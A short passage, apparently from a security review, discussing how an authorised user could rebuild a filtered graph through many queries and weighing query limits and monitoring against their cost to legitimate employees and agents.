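Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised user could still rebuild the true graph by asking many questions, because the system filters the answers. They consider this unlikely when only employees can use the system, and suggest limiting and monitoring the number of queries. Such limits could slow an extraction attack like Xi's, but they would also hinder employees and agents that legitimately ask many questions.
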